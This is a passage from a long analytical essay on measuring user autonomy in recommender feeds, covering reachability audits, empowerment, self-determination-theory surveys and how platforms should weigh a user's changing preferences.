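where p·q is the rating it had predicted. A nature series with the list (0, 1) has a predicted rating of 1. If she rates it 5, her list becomes (3, 4), the documentary scores 4, and its chance rises from 9 to 51 per cent. If the only film she can rate is another thriller, she does best to rate it 1, which lowers her first entry to 1.5 and gives the documentary a 25 per cent chance.

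| Unseen film | Chance now | Best chance if she rates the nature series | Best chance if she rates another thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Documentary | 9% | 51% | 25% |
| Docudrama | 24% | 33% | 33% |

The docudrama's chance of being recommended can never exceed one in three. Its list is exactly halfway between the other two, so its score is always their average and cannot be higher than both. A system that always recommended the top-scoring film would never choose it for anyone. Dean and colleagues prove that, in general, such a system can recommend only the items whose lists are corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the lists.

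### What the audits found

Dean and colleagues tested models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from MovieLens. When a model described each film with 16 numbers, their audit could confirm that about 60 per cent of the catalogue was available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, the figure was about 99 per cent. These are minimum figures, because the audit checks only one possible route to each film. The films it could not confirm as available tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings. If the system never recommends these films, they will collect fewer new ratings, and retraining the model could entrench the problem. Small models did even worse on listening data from the music service Last.fm.

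Users also need to control more ratings to benefit from a larger model. When people could revise all their past ratings, those with long histories could reach more films under a large model, but those with short histories could reach more under a small one. When they could only react to five new films, they could reach more under small models, and slightly more if the five were chosen at random than if they were the five with the highest predicted ratings.

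Curmei and colleagues found that what people get to rate has a similar effect. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, they compared matrix factorisation with a "neighbourhood" model, which recommends items similar to those a user has rated highly. In the neighbourhood model, rating the next films in line had little effect because those films were so alike, while revising past ratings worked much better.

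The neighbourhood model also disadvantaged less popular films whatever users did. Even if everyone acted to make each film as likely as possible to be recommended, its chance still closely followed its average rating (a rank correlation of 0.94). Under matrix factorisation, the correlation fell from 0.87 with ordinary behaviour to 0.57 when users acted this way. In that best case, matrix factorisation also showed no clear popularity bias on music or news data.

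More randomness raised the average film's best chance but reduced lift. A lottery makes everything possible, but users don't control it.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. Researchers introduced it as a source of motivation for artificial agents. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as a channel capacity, the most information that a communication line can carry:

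empowerment = the maximum, over p(a), of I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is what the agent later senses, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits one learns about S′ from knowing A. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over actions. If someone can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes, her empowerment is log₂N bits. It is zero if her actions make no difference to what she later senses.

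The maximum matters because many actions may have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. The mutual information is only about 0.08 bits if a person picks actions at random, but a full bit if they pick the last action half the time, which correctly reflects the two available outcomes. Like reachability, empowerment describes what a person could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the maximising behaviour is used to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do.

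In the film example, the user's rating is the action and the recommended film is the outcome. Her empowerment is about 0.22 bits if she rates the nature series and 0.16 bits if she rates the other thriller. Complete control over the three films would give her log₂3, or 1.58 bits.

Reachability measures a user's influence over one item at a time, while empowerment summarises her influence over the whole set of outcomes. Diversity measures how different the items on a slate are from each other. A system that ignored her and filled every slate with a random mixture would score well on diversity. Any item could turn up, but her reachability lift would be 1 (no change) and her empowerment zero. A system that filled the slate with whichever genre she named would score badly on diversity but well on reachability and empowerment.

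### Floors and added terms

A designer could turn reachability into a constraint by setting a floor:

maximise E[V(s, x)] subject to ρ*(u, i) ≥ ρ_min for every protected item i

If the documentary is protected and the floor is 40 per cent, the system must let the user rate the nature series, because rating another thriller gets her only to 25 per cent.

Empowerment would fit more naturally as an extra term in the objective, E[V(s, x)] + λ × empowerment. The other thriller has a predicted rating of 3 and the nature series has 1, so the system would offer the nature series only if λ exceeded about 30, which would make one bit of empowerment worth more than 30 rating points. The theory of empowerment does not determine the value of λ.

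Diversity is the easiest of the three to add because a re-ranking step can calculate it from the slate alone. Calculating reachability or empowerment also requires computing what the system would have recommended if the user had acted differently.

A floor doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. Curmei and colleagues prove that adding one suitably chosen entry to every list can put every item within reach without changing any current prediction. In the example, the docudrama's new entry is 0.71 and the new entries for the user, thriller and documentary are 0, so all the scores stay the same. If the user then gives a 5 to another docudrama with the same list, the unseen docudrama scores 4.25 and overtakes the thriller at 4.13. Without the new entry, it would have scored 3.13.

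The proof assumes that users can rate enough varied items and that ratings have no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't guarantee the result on a five-star scale. It also doesn't show whether predictions stay as accurate after people give new ratings.

### Whether more options are better

These measures count a worthless item the same as a valuable one. A platform could raise its availability figure by making thousands of near-identical clips reachable, without making anyone freer in any sense Raz cared about. He held that autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue what is good, and that bad options add nothing to it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds both claims too strong, and Wall argues that some people can need access to bad options. A simple count is still the wrong measure on any of these views.

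More options can reduce autonomy. Wall gives the example of enticing options, which draw people away from plans they had made, as the short clips did in the model of enrichment and temptation. People also have an interest in closing off options for themselves. If a recovering gambler has blocked betting videos, a rule that kept every item reachable would undo her decision.

The best response is to protect a chosen set of items instead of the whole catalogue, and to leave out whatever the user has excluded. Wall's idea of "vital options", the options a person needs to continue the life she has chosen, suggests what to include. For someone who plays the bagpipes, these might be the few channels that teach the instrument. But somebody has to draw up the list, and the platform would need to know about the user's projects, much as it would under the reflective conception.

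The worry about overwhelming people applies less here, because an item can be reachable without appearing on the screen, so a slate of ten need not get longer. The burden comes from the controls instead, as it did for the participants who found 19 value sliders too many.

### The effort of reaching

Maximum reachability assumes a user who knows exactly how the model works and acts on that knowledge perfectly. Curmei and colleagues therefore call it a "necessary but not sufficient" condition. A low score shows that a user can't get to an item by the actions tested, but even when the score is high, the actions needed may be ones that nobody would find.

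Reaching an item may also require changing many ratings. Dean and colleagues' guarantee that a user can reach every available item applies once she can change at least as many suitably varied ratings as there are numbers in each list. For the model with the best availability, that could mean 512 ratings. She may also have to rate insincerely. In the example, a user who enjoyed the other thriller would have to give it one star to improve her chances of seeing the documentary. Dean and colleagues include a cost in their definition for this reason, but they warn that if this cost doesn't match real behaviour, the analysis "may lend an appearance of fairness without substance".

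Both papers also analyse a single round of recommendations from a model that scores the whole catalogue. On a large platform, candidate generation discards most items before ranking begins, so an audit of the ranking model alone would overstate what people can reach.

Better controls can make it easier for users to reach different recommendations. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users tried to move their recommendations closer to another user's. Requests in ordinary language closed 30 to 45 per cent of the gap left by genre and decade filters, although the simulated users could see the feed they were aiming for.

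Another weakness of empowerment is that it counts influence people don't intend. If a feed changed completely whenever someone paused on a video, she would have a lot of influence over what came next but might be unable to steer it. She may also have influence she doesn't know about and so can't use. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have from the control it believes it has, and a setting buried four menus deep adds only to the first.

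### Variety chosen by the platform

Diversity often serves as a proxy for autonomy because it is easy to measure and seems to reduce narrowness. In *Beyond Algorethics*, for example, Machidon (2025) argues that filter bubbles affect individual autonomy and lists more diverse exposure among the remedies. Platforms may have other reasons to want diversity. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) observes that diversity measures regularly have to be justified by their effect on individual-level metrics such as retention.

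A varied slate does introduce people to things they couldn't have chosen because they had never heard of them, and Dean and colleagues' result with random films suggests that reacting to a varied selection gives users slightly more reach. But the platform still decides which variety to offer. A user who gets three opera clips a day because of a diversity quota has no more say over her feed than before, and she may feel she has less if she can't turn them off.

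Diversity figures can also be misleading. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. They varied how often people followed recommendations and retrained the recommender as new choices came in. At the end of the Last.fm simulation, the people who relied most on recommendations had the most varied consumption. The effect was weaker on Amazon. But each person's consumption became less varied over time, however much they relied on recommendations.

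The decline also occurred when people never followed a recommendation, so the feedback loop, in which the system learns from choices it has shaped, cannot be its only cause. The simulation's rule for independent choice may have caused some of the narrowing, because it drew 40 per cent of the candidates from a person's own past favourites and another 40 per cent from generally popular items.

The measure of individual diversity is also a poor guide to the options people have. It measures how evenly people consume the items they have already tried, so someone who plays three artists equally often counts as more diverse than someone with a few favourites among three hundred. Barlacchi and colleagues found that one algorithm increased measured diversity on Last.fm mainly by spreading people's listening more evenly across music they already played. On Amazon, shoppers who branched out mostly converged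 on products that were already popular.

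## Autonomy as a psychological need that can be surveyed

Psychologists who study autonomy are more interested in whether users feel in charge of a feed than in what users could do with it, which is what reachability and empowerment measure. On the psychologists' conception, a ranking respects users' autonomy if they experience their use of the feed as self-directed, and a platform can find that out by asking them.

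### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that everyone has three basic needs: competence (feeling capable and effective), relatedness (feeling connected to others) and autonomy (experiencing what they do as their own). *The index of autonomous functioning* (Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan, 2012) contrasts autonomous behaviour, which people endorse and find consistent with their values and interests, with behaviour that feels controlled, whether by pressure from other people or by internal pressure such as guilt. Someone who checks a group chat every ten minutes because she would be ashamed to miss something is controlled in this sense, although nobody has told her to.

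This conception of autonomy is close to Frankfurt's idea of acting on desires that one endorses. The psychologists add the empirical claim that people who satisfy these needs do better in measurable ways.

Autonomy in this sense differs from independence, because people can rely on others willingly or under pressure. *On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning* applies the distinction to teenagers by examining their motives for deciding alone or leaving decisions to others. A listener who happily lets a streaming service choose her music is autonomous even though she depends on it, while one who builds every playlist by hand because he fears his friends will mock his taste is independent but controlled.

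Having many choices is also different from autonomy, though designers often treat them as the same. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (2024), a review of technologies for changing behaviour, found several papers that proposed to support autonomy by giving users more choice over their tasks or outcomes. More choice helps if it lets people do something they care about, but more colour themes would not help a user who feels unable to close the app.

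Varshney, who wants to bring this research into recommender design, describes autonomy in the theory as flexibility and control over processes and outcomes, citing an article by Ryan and Deci. That article, *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), defines autonomy as regulation by the self, and its opposite as regulation without self-endorsement. The difference matters for a feed because a new settings page may give a user more control over the ranking without making her any more inclined to endorse the time she spends on it.

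### The Index of Autonomous Functioning

Varshney proposes measuring autonomy with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire that Weinstein and her co-authors developed. They began with 198 statements and kept the 15 that best distinguished between people and clearly belonged to one of three subscales. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("completely true"). The averages below come from the first sample of 1,432 people.

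| Subscale | Example statement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Self-congruence | "My actions are congruent with who I really am" | 3.90 |
| Interest-taking | "I like to investigate my feelings" | 3.87 |
| Susceptibility to control | "I often pressure myself" | 2.65 |

Interest-taking means reflecting openly on one's own reactions, including uncomfortable ones. Each subscale score is the average of five answers, and

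total = self-congruence + interest-taking − susceptibility to control

The total can range from −3 to 9. In the first sample it averaged 5.07, with a standard deviation of 1.60.

In a later sample of 160 students, those with higher total scores were more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.45) and less depressed (−0.40). However, the susceptibility-to-control subscale had a correlation of 0.52 with depression, while the interest-taking subscale had almost none. The three subscales are also only loosely related to each other. A ranking could raise the total by making people more introspective or by making them feel less pressured, which are quite different outcomes, so a platform should report the subscales separately.

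### From a person's score to a ranking's score

Because the index measures people rather than systems, Varshney proposes averaging it over a system's users, as earlier researchers did when they assessed technologies for older adults. But an average alone can't show what the system contributed, since a hiking forum might outscore a gossip app simply because different people join it.

Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose a platform randomly gives half of a group of users its ordinary engagement ranking and the other half a ranking that also follows their requests. After six months it surveys everyone, including those who have stopped using the app, because leaving them out would make a ranking look better if it drove away the people it bothered most. The results below are invented.

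| Average score | Engagement ranking | Ranking that follows requests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-congruence | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Interest-taking | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| Susceptibility to control | 2.70 | 2.64 |
| Total | 5.05 | 5.21 |

The estimated effect of the new ranking is 5.21 − 5.05 = 0.16, or a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,600 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.27. With 100 in each, it would run from about −0.28 to 0.60, so the platform could not tell whether the new ranking raised or lowered the score. Large platforms can easily recruit thousands of people, but most academic researchers cannot. A company would also need permission to use the scale, because the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Index of Autonomous Functioning (IAF)* page allows free use only for academic purposes.

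Varshney then suggests designing recommenders with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its output. For a feed, engineers could collect survey answers under many rankings, train a model to predict a user's answer from the slates she saw, and reward the recommender for slates with high predicted answers. The index is poorly suited to this because one score would cover thousands of slates without showing which ones mattered. Questions about a single session would link the answers to the slates more closely. Either way, the recommender would be optimizing for the score, and might learn to raise it without making anyone more autonomous.

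### A lasting trait and a changing feed

Weinstein and her colleagues designed the index to measure a lasting trait, which they think people develop over many years of experience. The instructions ask about respondents' experiences "on the whole", which includes work, family and everything else. Even if a feed made someone feel much freer for an hour a day, her answers might hardly change.

The student sample completed the index three times over six months. Weinstein and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. This figure appears to describe the reliability of the three scores averaged together. The accompanying test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.67 between any two occasions, so individual scores vary more over time than 0.86 suggests. Nobody had tried to change these students' autonomy, so their stable scores don't prove that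 a feed couldn't change it.

Because the trait is stable, if the platform also surveyed everyone at the start and adjusted for those answers, it could detect the difference in the example with about 860 people per group instead of nearly 1,600 (for an 80 per cent chance of detection). The measurement would be more precise, but the trait wouldn't respond any faster.

The index's developers used a different questionnaire to measure day-to-day experience. In one of their studies, 342 adults completed the index once, then reported every evening for a week how far the day had satisfied their three needs. People with higher index scores tended to report more autonomy each day. A platform interested in the effects of its ranking would do better to use something like those evening reports than the index.

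### Scales for a technology or a session

The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *METUX Scales* page lists four questionnaires that psychologists have developed to measure how a particular technology satisfies or frustrates people's needs at different levels. For TikTok, they could cover its buttons and menus (interface), watching videos (task), keeping up with friends (behaviour) and the user's life as a whole.

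A 2023 study that refined these scales surveyed 1,221 people, about 300 for each of Facebook, TikTok and two university learning platforms. Among TikTok users, 9 per cent scored above the midpoint for both autonomy satisfaction with the interface and autonomy frustration in their lives, as did 5 per cent of Facebook users. These people found the app responsive to their wishes but felt that it interfered with their freedom elsewhere. A survey about the controls alone would have counted them as successes. Need satisfaction and frustration in people's lives as a whole correlated weakly or not at all with how often they used the technology, which is another reason not to infer felt autonomy from engagement.

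*Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* presents a scale tested on four samples totalling 821 people, and *Introducing the Fundamental User Needs (FUN) Scales* (Mugge, 2025) offers one for interactions with designed products. These scales suit a randomised comparison of rankings better than the index does, because their questions concern what the experiment changes.

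Some studies of feeds use their own questions about a single session. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) uses seven-point ratings of four statements about control, such as "I could change direction at any time", and three about agency, including "I understood why the system recommended this content". Understanding may well help people feel in charge. In *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm*, Niu, Vishnuvardhan and Punnam (2025) found that users of a chatbot for steering video recommendations felt more agency when they understood the algorithm better. But a user can also understand that a feed shows her arguments because she can't resist them. If she then agreed with the statement, the feed would score higher on agency even though she can't resist what it shows her.

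### What experiments on feeds have measured

No published comparison of two rankings appears to have used the Index of Autonomous Functioning. Several recent studies have measured related feelings.

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users for one week with their normal feed and a second with a less personalised one. In the second week they used TikTok less often and for less time, felt more in control of their use and enjoyed it less. The study combined daily surveys with screenshots of usage, so the fall in use doesn't depend on people's memories. But everyone used the feeds in the same order, and a week of reporting on one's TikTok habits might itself increase self-control. If the result holds up, a less personalised feed can make people feel more self-directed, which a ranking based on enjoyment or viewing time would not account for.

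A larger experiment shows that a proper comparison is practical. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, used the Digital Services Act to run a two-week field experiment on TikTok's personalisation with 612 people in the EU. They studied mental health, problematic use and political polarisation, not autonomy. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations on a needs scale. Two weeks is probably too short for the index but long enough for questions about the app.

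In the Compass field study, the two groups differed in felt control by about one standard deviation, but the sample was so small that the true difference could be far smaller. Barua and colleagues also assigned people to the two versions alternately instead of at random. Compass regularly notified its users of what it was doing on their behalf, so some of the gap may reflect how visible the control was.

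Monge Roffarello and De Luca tried to rely less on self-report in a laboratory study of TikTok. They replaced infinite scroll and autoplay with small design changes, and measured agency through interaction logs and time-estimation tasks as well as questionnaires. They treated the time estimates as an indirect sign of how much agency people experienced in the moment. This approach could reveal effects that participants don't notice or don't admit to, although the study tested changes to the interface, not the ranking.

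How much control people want is separate from how much they feel they have. Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation-as-Experience*, asked 168 people about imaginary conversations with a recommender, including whether the system or the user should take the initiative. They found that people's preferences about this were consistent across purposes. A single target for felt control could therefore suit some users badly, because initiative that one person welcomes can feel like interference to another.

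### Feeling autonomous while being steered

The main objection to all these surveys is that people can feel autonomous while somebody else is steering them. If manipulation works by staying hidden, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue, its victims have no reason to report it, and a skilful manipulator might get better survey results than a clumsy one. Controls can also mislead people. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls could increase users' satisfaction, and other research in which people failed to notice large effects of working controls.

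The opposite error can also occur, because a perfectionist who strongly agrees with "I often pressure myself" will score lower on the index under any ranking, even one she designed herself.

Defenders of surveys can reply that felt autonomy is evidence of autonomy rather than its definition, much as feeling well is evidence of health. This is a good reply, but the strength of the evidence depends on how obviously the platform steers people. Suppose 80 per cent of users who direct their own viewing say they feel in control. If the platform steers people with constant notifications, perhaps only 30 per cent of the steered users would say the same. A "yes" is then 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely from a self-directed user as from a steered one. If the steering is subtle and 75 per cent of the steered users feel in control, the ratio falls to about 1.07, and the platform learns almost nothing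 from the answer.

The feeling of autonomy also matters for its own sake, because if autonomy is a psychological need, people who feel controlled are missing something important even when nobody is manipulating them. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, young adults' satisfaction with their news feeds seemed closely tied to how much control they felt they had. One participant said that users of an engagement-ranked feed "are no longer themselves". A platform should take such complaints seriously without waiting for proof of manipulation, but it has less reason to conclude from an absence of complaints that nothing is wrong.

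Researchers can check whether users' feeling of control is accurate by comparing it with what users can actually do. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* uses controlled experiments to test how much people can influence TikTok's main feed. If such experiments showed that a feed did not respond to users who felt in control of it, the survey would be measuring an illusion of control. If the feed responded well but users felt powerless, designers would need to make the controls easier to find or their effects easier to see.

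Responsiveness tests would still miss a feed that follows every instruction while influencing what people ask for. To look for this, a platform could tell a random half of its survey respondents how the ranking had chosen their last ten videos, including what it had inferred about them, and then ask all respondents how self-directed they felt. If the informed half felt less self-directed, the other half's sense of self-direction would depend partly on not knowing how their videos were chosen. If the informed half felt more self-directed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an explanation can make people feel more in charge without giving them more influence over the feed.

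## Which self has authority when preferences change

Survey answers also depend on when the platform asks. A user can judge a feed by her preferences before, during or after using it, and these judgments can conflict. Philosophers often describe this as a disagreement between earlier and later "selves", meaning the same person at different times.

Sometimes two of the three verdicts agree. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines that at one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather stay off it than spend half an hour there. Once he has logged on, he wants the half hour. When he logs off, his original preferences return. Most people would side with the self at one o'clock, perhaps because the later change of mind was so brief.

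A lasting change is harder to judge. Suppose a user values each essay in her feed at +1 and each outrage clip at −1. A ranking policy shows her two essays and eight clips. Afterward, she values each essay at −1 and each clip at +2.

| Policy | Score by her first preferences | Score by her last preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Two essays and eight clips (her tastes change) | 2 − 8 = −6 | −2 + 16 = +14 |
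| Ten essays (her tastes stay the same) | +10 | +10 |

If the platform goes by her last preferences, it should choose the policy that converted her, which scores 14 against 10. That policy serves her original tastes badly, but it gives her new ones that are easier to satisfy. A platform that only asked people whether they liked their current feed would choose the same policy, and could truthfully report that its users were happier.

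### A reward function that changes with the user

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues build this conflict into the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
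- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to a step when she is in state θ.

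A person's state of mind when she evaluates a step can differ from her state of mind when it happens, as when the essay reader considers becoming a fan of outrage clips. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The invented case is ambiguous because showing her ten essays is best by her first preferences, while showing her ten clips is best by her last.

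The designer has to decide which θ scores each step. Three simple choices are

initial: Σ R_θ₀(step t)

real-time: Σ R_θₜ(step t)

final: Σ R_θ_H(step t)

where the sum runs over all the steps, θ₀ is her state at the start, θₜ her state at step t and θ_H her state at the end. The table applies these and four other objectives from the paper to the invented case. It assumes that the two essays come first, that her tastes change after the fourth clip, and that they would have stayed the same without the system.

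| Objective | Preferences that count | Two essays, eight clips | Ten essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those she starts with | −6 | +10 |
| Real-time | Those she has when she sees each item | +6 | +10 |
| Final | Those she ends with | +14 | +10 |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | −6 | +10 |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each item, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Not allowed | +10 |
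| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next item only | Never chosen | Chosen |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects | −6 or +14 | +10 or −10 |

A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period is using something close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. This objective favours the essays here only because the series is short. As in the earlier example of cooking and political videos, a longer series favours changing the user's preferences, and here the conversion scores higher from the fifteenth item. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for two sets of preferences with a one-way change between them. If the average score after the change can exceed the best average without it, the real-time objective will favour causing the change over a long enough period.

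The initial objective protects the essay reader, but it would protect a conspiracy theorist just as firmly. If he began to lose interest in conspiracies on his own, a system optimizing for his initial preferences would score better by reviving that interest. Asking him for his preferences again every few months might not help, because he might ask for more conspiracies.

An appeal to reflection can also favor the final self. Kanwal and Tran, for example, would limit a person's later dissatisfaction, judging her whole history by her final preferences. The converted user would then object to little except the two essays. Their proposal also aims to restrict manipulation, but this limit alone would allow the conversion.

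These totals are valid only if a point means the same to both selves, so that her later +2 is twice her earlier +1. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. Each self would also have a reason to exaggerate. If the essay reader could block the conversion by scoring clips at −100, the clip fan could respond with +1,000, and both would have reason to keep giving more extreme scores.

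### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that doesn't favour the user's preferences at any one moment. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among these policies, the designer picks one for which no other is better by some of those preferences and worse by none. The idea comes from game theory, where one can ask whether any party to a deal would rather walk away, and here the parties are the user's possible selves.

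Suppose doing nothing means an empty screen, which scores 0 by any preferences. If the feed has ten places and the user could have either set of tastes, it must contain five or six essays and fill the rest with clips. Six essays and four clips score +2 by both sets. A feed of ten essays fails because it scores −10 by the converted tastes. Yet a user who sees only essays never acquires those tastes, so the rule rejects the all-essay feed on behalf of a self who will exist only if the platform creates her.

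The result changes if doing nothing means leaving her with ten essays by writers she already follows. By her first preferences, those essays score +10, and replacing any of them with a clip lowers the score by 2. Doing nothing is then the only policy that passes. It always passes, since it is as good as itself, and each additional set of preferences she could acquire may rule out more alternatives. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing passes.

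Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers who find no other acceptable policy should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for an optional feature but less helpful for a feed that already exists. Kanwal and Tran argue that such a rule becomes trivial unless designers add an account of which preference changes are better than others.

That account cannot come from the scores. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired, scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case has exactly the same mathematical structure as that of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no objective based only on the scores can favor both choices.

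Suppose the essays and clips in the invented case swap places, so that the user begins by liking outrage clips and ends up loving essays. The totals are still −6 and +14, but many people would call this change an education. A platform could justify the different verdicts by deciding that essays are better than clips, but it would then be imposing its own taste. Philosophers have looked for the difference in how the change came about.

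### Whether she would accept how the change happened

John Christman's historical account of autonomy, which he published in 1991, asks about the process that produced a desire. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, applies it to advertising and social media. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to how it was happening, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
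2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Aylsworth compares two people who get all their news from social media. Maya's sites are designed to maximise her viewing time, and show her stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears until she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his site that he wants to read a wide range of viewpoints, but reads only a few partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements that subtly suggest wide reading will make him more attractive, and he starts to read more widely. Maya and Ricardo are both manipulated, but Maya would reject the process if she understood it, while Ricardo might accept it.

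Christman's account can give different verdicts on two changes with identical scores, as it needs to. In the essay reader's case, the ranking may have learned that stories about crime near her home kept her watching, and she would be appalled to find out. Her new taste for clips would then fail the first condition, and the +14 would carry little authority. Or she may have asked the feed to help her understand why her brother finds these clips so compelling, and be content with how it did so.

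Christman's account can also give different verdicts on the same technique, depending on whether the particular user would accept it. Aylsworth would consent to an app's reminders about his streak of daily exercise or language practice, since they promote a goal he has set for himself. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, use Duolingo, a language app whose notifications sometimes include a guilt trip, to illustrate how companies create artificial dependency.

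The main difficulty is that the user who answers the question has already been converted. The second and third conditions exclude someone who is too absorbed to think or who has been through something like brainwashing, but they don't clearly exclude someone who reflects calmly using values the feed gave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether considering a person's history avoids the problems of relying on her reflection. Asking the essay reader in advance would avoid this, but it would let her earlier self veto changes she might later be glad of.

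To apply the account, a platform would need to record what it showed a user, why the ranking favoured those items and what it had inferred about her weaknesses. It would then have to explain this to her while she was away from the feed and ask whether she would have agreed to it. The explanation would be partly guesswork, because the platform seldom knows what she would otherwise have come to like. The method also wouldn't work for young children, who Aylsworth thinks probably can't reflect in the required way.

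### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Part of the change in the example is that the user stopped liking essays, which had almost vanished from her feed. The political theorist Jon Elster studied changes like this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it shifts to fit the available options without the person intending it. He contrasts this with deliberately training yourself to want what you can have.

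The philosopher Ben Colburn agrees that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, and argues that they do so because the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. If a user says she finds essays dull, but in fact lost interest because the feed stopped offering them, she hasn't really decided against essays. Colburn's test is harder to pass than Christman's in one respect, because a hidden cause counts against a preference even if the user would have accepted that cause after learning of it.

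This concern applies more clearly to the fall in the value of essays (from +1 to −1) than to the rise in the value of clips (from −1 to +2). The clips were available throughout, so she wasn't making the best of their absence. She may have come to like them through repeated exposure, which could be objectionable for other reasons. A platform that corrected for adaptive preferences might therefore discount her new dislike of essays but accept her new enthusiasm for clips. If it restored the essays to +1, the two-essay policy would score 2 + 16 = +18, even more than before, so correcting for adaptation doesn't necessarily favour the first self.

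Narrow tastes alone also don't show that someone's preferences have adapted to limited options. Rubel and colleagues describe someone who grows up in an insular religious community and absorbs its idea of an adequate range of options. She can act on all her preferences, yet they think she lacks an important kind of freedom. They also warn that a hypothetical case doesn't justify conclusions about whether any real person's values are authentic. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, adds that victims of severe oppression may not meet his conditions for autonomy anyway, if their circumstances effectively prevent them from reflecting.

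A platform would need to record when it made each kind of item scarce and whether the user's interest fell before or after. It could then recommend some essays again for a few weeks and ask whether she had missed them. If her interest returned, scarcity would be a likely explanation for the loss. If it did not, the platform would learn less, because she might have outgrown essays or her adaptation to their scarcity might have become permanent.

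### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group that makes decisions together. The present self decides by a weighted average of their utilities, including those of the future selves that each option would bring into being. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, he compares the present self to somebody who temporarily holds power on behalf of a collective. On this view, the present self has obligations to the selves who will live with its decisions, and perhaps to earlier selves whose sacrifices put it in that position.

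In the invented case, let w be the weight of the first self and 1 − w the weight of the last. The two policies then score

two essays and eight clips: −6w + 14(1 − w) = 14 − 20w

ten essays: 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10

The conversion wins only if w is below 0.2, and with equal weights it loses 4 to 10. A designer who accepted this approach could therefore reject the conversion without giving the first self a veto. A large enough gain to the last self can still outweigh the first self's objection. If the converted user enjoyed clips at +5 instead of +2, the last self's score would be 38, and the conversion would win 16 to 10 with equal weights.

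The answer depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew recognises that how to set them is an open question. Suppose a designer weights each self by how long it lasts. If the user had her original tastes for one month on the platform and will have the new ones for a year, the first self gets a weight of 1/13, and the weighting favours the conversion. If the designer also counts the ten years before she joined, the first self gets more than 90 per cent, and the weighting counts strongly against the conversion. A platform with an interest in the result could choose whichever period suited it.

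Weighting also doesn't account for whether a later self came about through persuasion, exploitation or ordinary growth. A platform could give less weight to selves it had created illegitimately, but it would need something like Christman's conditions to identify them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if a person revises them at each decision. If the user always gives most weight to her present tastes, she might reject the clips in January, drift towards them for other reasons, and choose them in June.

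Pettigrew's argument gives a person's present self the power to weigh all her selves because it is one of them, and that reason does not apply to a platform weighing them for her. A recommender could respect this difference by asking her how much her expected future tastes should count. It would also need dated reports of her preferences on a common scale, and a forecast of her tastes under each ranking it was considering. The forecast is probably the hardest part, and small errors in it could change which ranking the recommender chooses.

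### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

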